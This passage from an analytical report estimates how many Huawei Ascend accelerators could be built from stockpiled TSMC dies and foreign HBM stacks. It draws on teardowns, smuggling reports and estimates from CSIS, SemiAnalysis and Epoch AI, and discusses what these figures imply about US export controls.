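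Patel and colleagues also cited a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue since the start of 2025. This is weaker evidence than a record of HBM deliveries to Faraday would be, because higher prices or sales of other products could also raise a distributor's revenue. SemiAnalysis is the only public source of evidence for SPIL's role, the removal of the memory in China and any delivery to Huawei.

### The 2026 reports of smuggling

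In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar route that had begun to catch on among smugglers. According to Stan's summary, one smuggler owned a chip design firm whose processors were too weak to sell to any data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attached Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors. The packages then went through Hong Kong to mainland China, where workshops recovered the memory.

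This is close to what SemiAnalysis had alleged, and TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* noted that the method was not new. The Information interviewed smugglers and Huawei customers, so its report is separate evidence that the practice exists. The report does not confirm the allegation against CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL, because it covers later shipments and, as TechRadar pointed out, does not name companies, give shipment volumes or mention any seizures.

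Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* asked whether the practice was smuggling if the exports were technically legal. For an unlisted customer, the answer would depend on whether the package qualified as a processor. A firm that designed its processor only to get memory past the export control would have a much weaker case than one that sold a slow chip to customers who used it. If the customer were Huawei, the last transfer would need a licence in either case.

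Prices suggest that foreign memory had become scarce in China by then. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The 910C uses eight stacks of the older HBM2E, so this price does not apply to it directly. But eight stacks of HBM3E would cost about $32,000, which shows how much a smuggler could earn.

If these shipments began in 2026, they cannot explain the memory in the two 910Cs that TechInsights examined, because the laboratory had its samples by early October 2025. That memory could have come from the shipments that SemiAnalysis alleged for early 2025 or from purchases made before the restriction, and the stacks might look much the same in either case. A stack removed from another package might have damage or traces of the earlier connection. Stan reports that many crack or warp in the process. TechInsights'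 public statements on the 910C mention no such signs, but a laboratory trying only to identify the manufacturer might not look for them.

### Customs data and enforcement records

South Korea's export statistics could show large changes in HBM trade but are poorly suited to identifying the final user, because HBM usually goes first to a packaging site, which may be in a different country from both the memory maker and the customer. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026, based on SemiAnalysis data, that Korean HBM exports had shifted sharply away from Taiwan and towards Malaysia.

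The totals do not separate memory for an American accelerator from memory for a disguised shipment to China. The shift might reflect such shipments, since Southeast Asian packaging firms feature in The Information's account, but a big customer could also have moved its work to Malaysia, which has a large and legitimate packaging industry.

HBM packaged with a processor before it reaches China is especially hard to see in trade data. Korean records would show memory going to Taiwan or Malaysia, and records of the next shipment would show a processor going to Hong Kong or mainland China. Neither set would list HBM going from South Korea to China. An investigator would have to link the two shipments through the packaging firm's own records of what it received and built.

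Direct sales before the restriction should be easier to find. If Samsung delivered 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, exports to China should have risen steeply that month, unless the memory was shipped through other places. Monthly export figures by destination could test the estimate if they separated HBM from other memory, but they would not identify the Chinese companies that received the stacks.

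An enforcement case could provide much better evidence, because investigators can demand invoices, messages and shipping records. The Seagate settlement gave the value of disk drives Seagate had sold to Huawei, which no teardown could have shown. For HBM, accounts of the intermediaries come mainly from analysts and anonymous participants. Patel and colleagues credit their own disclosures, rather than an official penalty, with stopping the alleged CoAsia and Faraday shipments.

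### Why memory is harder to trace than a logic die

TSMC could trace the 910B's logic die to Sophgo because it had made the die to one customer's design. Samsung and SK Hynix cannot trace HBM to a buyer in the same way, because they sell identical stacks of their own design to many customers.

The maker of an HBM stack is comparatively easy to identify, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The buyers are far more varied. Every major AI chip company uses HBM, and Dawn lists satellite manufacturers, the internet company Tencent and the chip-design startup Haawking among the Chinese buyers of Samsung memory. Any of these companies could have owned a stack before Huawei did.

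A maker can name a stack's first buyer only if it has a record linking the stack, or at least its production lot, to a delivery. If Samsung had split a lot among three customers, for example, the lot number would narrow the search to those three, and the largest buyer would not necessarily be the one that supplied Huawei. The stack's serial number would identify the buyer if Samsung had recorded which serial numbers went into each delivery. The JEDEC standard requires a serial number in every stack but does not require the maker to keep such a record.

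Even a perfect list might identify only a distributor. If CoAsia handled all of Samsung's HBM distribution in Greater China, as Patel and colleagues say, Samsung's records could list CoAsia as the first buyer of a very large number of stacks. An investigator would then need CoAsia's records to find the next company, and that company's records to find the one after it. Tracing would fail if any of these companies had not logged serial numbers, had mixed stacks from several deliveries or had destroyed its files.

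Comparing serial numbers across many stacks could make up for some missing records. If the numbers in several 910Cs were close to those in another company's accelerator, the stacks might have come from the same delivery. The comparison would require working samples from both companies, and it would work only if the maker assigned serial numbers in order and usually shipped stacks with nearby numbers together. A match would make the other company only a lead for investigators, since it could have received its memory from the same distributor without ever dealing with Huawei.

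## Estimates of how many foreign parts Huawei held

Analysts estimate that Huawei obtained two to three million logic dies from TSMC, and that Chinese companies together acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. These parts would be enough for 750,000 to 1.6 million 910Cs, depending on the assumptions. Teardowns confirm that Huawei used such parts, but the quantities come from unnamed officials, one research firm's estimates, and assumptions about Huawei's share of the memory and how many chips fail in assembly.

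### From opened packages to a total

To estimate how many chips Huawei could build from a stockpile, an analyst starts with the number of dies and stacks that reached China and works out Huawei's share. The analyst then subtracts the parts already used, divides the rest by the number in each package, and allows for packages that fail during assembly.

Teardowns help mainly with the division, because they show how many dies and stacks a package holds. They can also indicate how common foreign parts are. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies. As evidence, they said that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired chips of both models and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They did not say how many chips this was. If it was a random sample of 20, at least 86 percent of the product line probably contained TSMC dies.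 But the chips were all early ones, so they are weak evidence about later production.

A teardown can identify the dies in an Ascend, but it cannot show how many Ascends Huawei had built or how many dies were still in storage. Estimates of the totals therefore depend on other sources, mainly CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), two SemiAnalysis articles (April and September 2025), and Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei's production.

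| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC-made dies | More than 2 million | Government officials who spoke to CSIS |
| TSMC-made dies | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Foreign HBM stacks in China | 13 million | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Huawei's share of those stacks | 80% | Epoch AI assumption |
| 910Cs that survive packaging | 75% | Industry sources who spoke to CSIS |
| Chips that survive packaging | 80% | Epoch AI assumption |
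| Parts in each 910C | 2 dies, 8 stacks | Huawei's engineers |

### TSMC-made dies

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. At two dies per package, two million would be enough for one million 910Cs. However, industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging:

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000

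Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a higher total of 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those figures don't allow for packaging losses, because they use every die (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000). If a quarter of the packages failed, the same dies would produce 600,000 910Bs and about 790,000 910Cs.

The figures of 2 million and 2.9 million are compatible, because the officials gave 2 million as a minimum. The value of the wafers does not show which is closer to the true number. Patel and colleagues put it at about $500 million, though in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* Dylan Patel said he had not personally been able to validate a figure of more than $500 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of this size fit on each wafer, for a total of about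 four million dies before any defects.

For 2.9 million of those to be usable, the yield would have to be about 72 percent. Only about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's chips were defect-free when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, according to CSIS, and at that rate Huawei would have received about 1.7 million good dies. Huawei's yield could have been higher, because Nvidia's die was larger, TSMC had several more years to improve the process, and Huawei could have accepted dies with a few faulty cores. The $500 million is therefore compatible with either estimate.

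Most later writers estimate about three million dies. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives "nearly three million". RAND researcher Lennart Heim also estimates about three million, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, according to the trade article *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Epoch AI repeats the $500 million wafer figure, and the House Select Committee on China took its valuation from SemiAnalysis. There may therefore be only two independent estimates, from CSIS's officials and from SemiAnalysis, or three if Heim's is also independent.

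McGuire also suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. He points out that Huawei's 2026 chips have less processing power than the 910C, which could mean that Huawei cannot make the older chip in China. But Huawei's switch to smaller dies, which suit SMIC better, would also explain the decline.

### Foreign HBM stacks

Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. CSIS does not give a number of stacks. The figure of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for 1.625 million packages, which Patel and colleagues round to 1.6 million.

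In SemiAnalysis's April article, Patel and colleagues described the 13 million stacks as Huawei's own stockpile, built up before any ban. In its September article, Patel and colleagues gave the same number for China as a whole. The difference matters because other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, also need HBM.

Epoch AI starts from the 13 million and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, with 80 percent of packages surviving. Epoch AI gives the 910B 64 GB of memory, equal to four stacks of 16 GB. The calculation runs as follows:

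- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks
- Already used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks
- Left at the start of 2026: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks
- Further 910Cs: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000

The result is sensitive to the assumed share. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks, the remainder would supply 150,000 more 910Cs, and if it received 90 percent, the remainder would supply 410,000. The packaging rate matters less, since using CSIS's 75 percent throughout would reduce the result from 280,000 to about 215,000.

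Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs for HBM smuggled in 2025. It treats unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the SemiAnalysis allegation, as sales of restricted memory. It converts that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $240 for a 16 GB stack, and again assigns 80 percent to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Since CoAsia allegedly sold the memory to Faraday, adding the excess revenue of both companies would count some stacks twice.

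### Which part runs out first

A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and a 64 GB 910B has one die and four stacks. Both chips need four stacks per die, so the mix of the two doesn't affect which part runs out first. Packaging losses don't affect it either, as long as a failed package wastes both its dies and its memory. Huawei runs out of dies first if it has more than four stacks per die, and out of memory first if it has fewer.

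| Assumed supply | Stacks per die | Runs out first | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs at 75% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million dies, 13 million stacks | 6.5 | Dies | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million dies, 13 million stacks | 4.5 | Dies | 1,450,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 2.9 million dies, 10.4 million stacks (80% share) | 3.6 | Memory | 1,300,000 | 975,000 |
| 3.9 million dies (1 million from SMIC), 13 million stacks | 3.3 | Memory | 1,625,000 | 1,220,000 |

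Making 1.6 million packages would therefore take more dies than even SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC supplied. Thirteen million stacks are enough for 3.25 million dies, so SMIC would have to add about 350,000 to TSMC's estimated 2.9 million.

SMIC could probably do this without much trouble. CSIS put its capacity at 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, with about 20 percent of Ascend dies fully working:

20,000 × 80 × 0.20 = 320,000 dies a month

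SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips, but it could make the 350,000 dies in about 11 months using a tenth of its capacity. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40 percent, which would halve that time, though CSIS's industry sources disputed the figure. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make many more dies in 2025, enough for one million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

Memory was therefore the more likely limit once SMIC's production grew, even if Huawei received all 13 million stacks. China's negotiating position also suggests this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

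### Comparison with Huawei's output in 2025

Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At or below 200,000 | Ascend production capacity |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs produced |
| Sources familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | AI chips |
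| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | Ascends shipped |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced |

Kessler told a congressional hearing on 12 June that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports this as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make. He may have meant only what Chinese factories could make, without the dies from TSMC, but the quoted passage does not specify. By CSIS's numbers, the dies for 200,000 910Cs would take up about a tenth of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity before packaging losses.

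If Kessler's figure of 200,000 covered all Ascends, it is hard to reconcile with both a large stockpile and a memory shortage. Huawei would have used only 1.6 million stacks in the year, and at that rate 13 million would last about eight years. Either the stockpile was much smaller than SemiAnalysis estimated, or something other than memory limited production, or Huawei made more chips than Kessler projected. Patel and colleagues called Kessler's figure significantly wrong.

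Bloomberg's sources also gave lower numbers than SemiAnalysis. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* reports, citing them, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Production of Ascend dies would rise from at most one million in 2025 to about 1.6 million, including inventory. If the chips other than 910Cs were 910Bs, the SemiAnalysis forecast would require about 1.46 million dies for 2025, before packaging losses.

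McGuire says SemiAnalysis expected the HBM shortage to limit output to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the firm's September article gives 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026. McGuire also describes his own high scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier.

The SemiAnalysis shipments can at least be compared with its own stockpile. If all the Ascends in its 2024 estimate were 910Bs, as most were, the two years break down as follows:

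| | Chips shipped | Dies | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all as 910Bs | 507,000 | 0.51 million | 2.03 million |
| 2025, 910Cs | 653,000 | 1.31 million | 5.22 million |
| 2025, other Ascends as 910Bs | 152,000 | 0.15 million | 0.61 million |
| Total in finished chips | 1,312,000 | 1.97 million | 7.86 million |
| Total used, if 75% of packages survive | | 2.6 million | 10.5 million |

On these figures, the 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered both years without any from SMIC. But Patel and colleagues include SMIC dies in the output, so some TSMC dies were probably still in storage at the end of 2025. That agrees with their September 2025 forecast that the TSMC stock would run out within nine months.

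The same calculation leaves about 2.5 million of the 13 million stacks unused, although Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Other Chinese companies could account for the difference. Epoch AI assumes they received 20 percent of the memory, which would be 2.6 million of the 13 million stacks. If so, Huawei would have had almost nothing left for 2026. Epoch AI estimates a larger remainder mainly because it subtracts fewer chips.

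Huawei's deployment claims give only a minimum number of 910Cs, because the company also sells the chip in other servers. Huawei says it had deployed 300 SuperPoDs by September 2025 and 1,000 a year later. At 384 accelerators each, these contain about 115,000 and 384,000 910Cs. These numbers are too low to rule out any of the estimates for 2025, including Kessler's.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, the same number that Huawei expected to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI took half of its total, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's plans. Both totals may therefore reflect the company's targets, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

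| Chip | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mainly stockpiled Samsung HBM2E |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Each of these chips has two logic dies, so 1.5 million chips need three million dies. That is almost double the 1.6 million that Bloomberg's sources expected for 2026. Huawei and SMIC may have expanded faster than planned, or the shipment target may have been too ambitious.

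SemiAnalysis had forecast a fall in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei could not reach one million Ascends without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's total is far higher, but only 240,000 of the chips in it use Chinese HBM. The two estimates of how many chips Chinese HBM can supply are therefore close. They are not independent, because Epoch AI bases its model of CXMT on SemiAnalysis's figures for wafer production.

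Computing power also grows less than the number of chips. Epoch AI rates a 950 at about half of an Nvidia H100, and its totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 of one. The 1.5 million chips in its estimate are therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power it expects Nvidia to produce that year.

The White House reportedly considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026, which look far too high. Two million would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the 13 million SemiAnalysis estimates China acquired, and Huawei had already used most of its share. Making that many would require a new source of memory, and Chinese HBM production was far below the volume needed.

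### Chinese HBM and the Ascend 950

Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, three quarters after the 950PR, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei had still not said where or how it made either chip's "in-house" memory.

Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 950PR is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, than to the usual kind of HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities by early 2026. In a purported photograph of the chip, what seem to be memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom product for Huawei.

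The 950PR's specifications suggest that it does not use the old Samsung stockpile. Four HBM2E stacks of the kind used in the 910C would provide the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, but they would hold only 64 GB, half of its 128 GB capacity. Eight stacks would hold enough but have twice the bandwidth. Huawei could run eight stacks at half speed, but that would waste scarce HBM for little gain.

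Lower bandwidth matters less for the 950PR because it is meant to process a user's prompt before the model starts to answer. A chip can process all the words of a prompt together, so it performs many operations for each byte it fetches. Huawei can then save real HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for training models and generating answers.

The 950DT has four memory stacks with a total bandwidth of 4 TB per second, or 1 TB per second each. The Samsung HBM2E in the 910C provides about 0.4 TB per second per stack, so the 950DT needs HBM3 or something comparable, either made in China or smuggled in. Huawei lists a 144 GB version and a 96 GB version. Epoch AI expects most of the 2026 chips to have 96 GB, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce stacks of eight dies than stacks of twelve.

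Epoch AI assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, and that Huawei gets 75 percent of the output. It also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, produces a tenth as much, all for Huawei, and that it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator. The gradual increase and the five-month delay together cut its estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

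Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that even this estimate may be too high. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026), by late October the company planned to start regular production although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, puts the usable share at just over 20 percent. On 25 November, Downing reported that no Chinese company had HBM in volume.

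With a five-month delay, wafers that CXMT started after July 2026 would not become finished accelerators until 2027. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would therefore need memory from wafers started in the first seven months of 2026, when CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities at most. Downing's report suggests that CXMT is also unlikely to have supplied much of the slower HBM3 instead.

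The first computing cluster built with the 950DT began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan. Reuters had reported in September that a 950DT card cost more than 250,000 yuan, so at that price the cluster could contain no more than 4,000 cards. The cluster shows that the chip exists outside Huawei's laboratories, but it is little evidence that Huawei was making hundreds of thousands.

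SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reported in September that Huawei's Xu Zhijun said production was too limited to meet demand within China. Huawei also reduced the planned size of its Ascend 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts attributed the cut to limited production and HBM supply. At the same time, Huawei brought the launch of the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027.

Prices rose across the Ascend range. Reuters' sources said the 950DT's price had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, and a 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. They blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying on the grey market for several times the price paid elsewhere. The 950PR's price rose by about 30 percent. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, a shortage of HBM cannot be the only reason for that increase,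 though buyers who could not get other Ascends may have turned to the 950PR.

### What the stockpile implies about export controls

Supporters of the controls see the foreign parts as a sign of weakness. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China said in a press release that Huawei's best chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea" (*Moolenaar*, 2025). McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and that its difficulties are evidence that the controls are working. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that China's growing disadvantage in AI chips was due "in significant part" to US and allied controls.

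CSIS is much more critical of how the United States introduced the controls, because the plan to restrict HBM leaked months in advance. CSIS compares this to debating a surprise attack and compromising by "attacking without the surprise". Patel told ChinaTalk that the United States had signalled the HBM ban for nine months.

These positions are largely compatible, because a company can depend on foreign parts and still have obtained millions of them. CSIS also believes that the controls slowed China down. SemiAnalysis criticises the delay but concludes that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. The disagreement is mainly about whether the damage from late and incomplete controls was temporary.

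Huawei may have used foreign parts in the 910C because they were better or cheaper than Chinese parts it could also have used, so their presence does not prove dependence. What happens as the stock runs out is a stronger test. If Huawei's output falls, or if it has to accept slower memory, the controls are limiting it. The 950PR's lower bandwidth and the shortage that Xu described are some evidence of this. If Huawei instead makes more chips with good Chinese HBM, that would suggest the controls had only delayed it.

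Arguing that the controls are effective also requires an estimate of how many accelerators Huawei would have made without them. Patel and colleagues put this at more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM. The higher figure assumes that SMIC would give Ascend a much larger share of its capacity, that packaging firms could keep up, and that customers would buy all the chips.

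Whether the controls came late depends on when Chinese companies bought the memory. If Samsung sold seven million stacks between the announcement and the deadline, a rule with immediate effect could have prevented the sale of more than half of the 13 million stacks. Those seven million would supply 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Samsung's delivery records could confirm or refute the sales figure.

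The TSMC dies point to a leak in the controls more than to a late rule, because the restriction on supplying Huawei already applied when TSMC made them. Memory that other companies bought lawfully and then passed on to Huawei points to both problems, because the China-wide rule came late and the older Huawei rule did not stop the transfers.

The amount of HBM still being smuggled is the hardest quantity to estimate. In Epoch AI's model, smuggled HBM supports about 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs across 2025 and 2026, or 10 percent of the model's total Ascend production for those years. This part of the model also has the weakest evidence. It is based on the revenue of two Taiwanese companies, and seizures or packaging firms' records would be a better basis.
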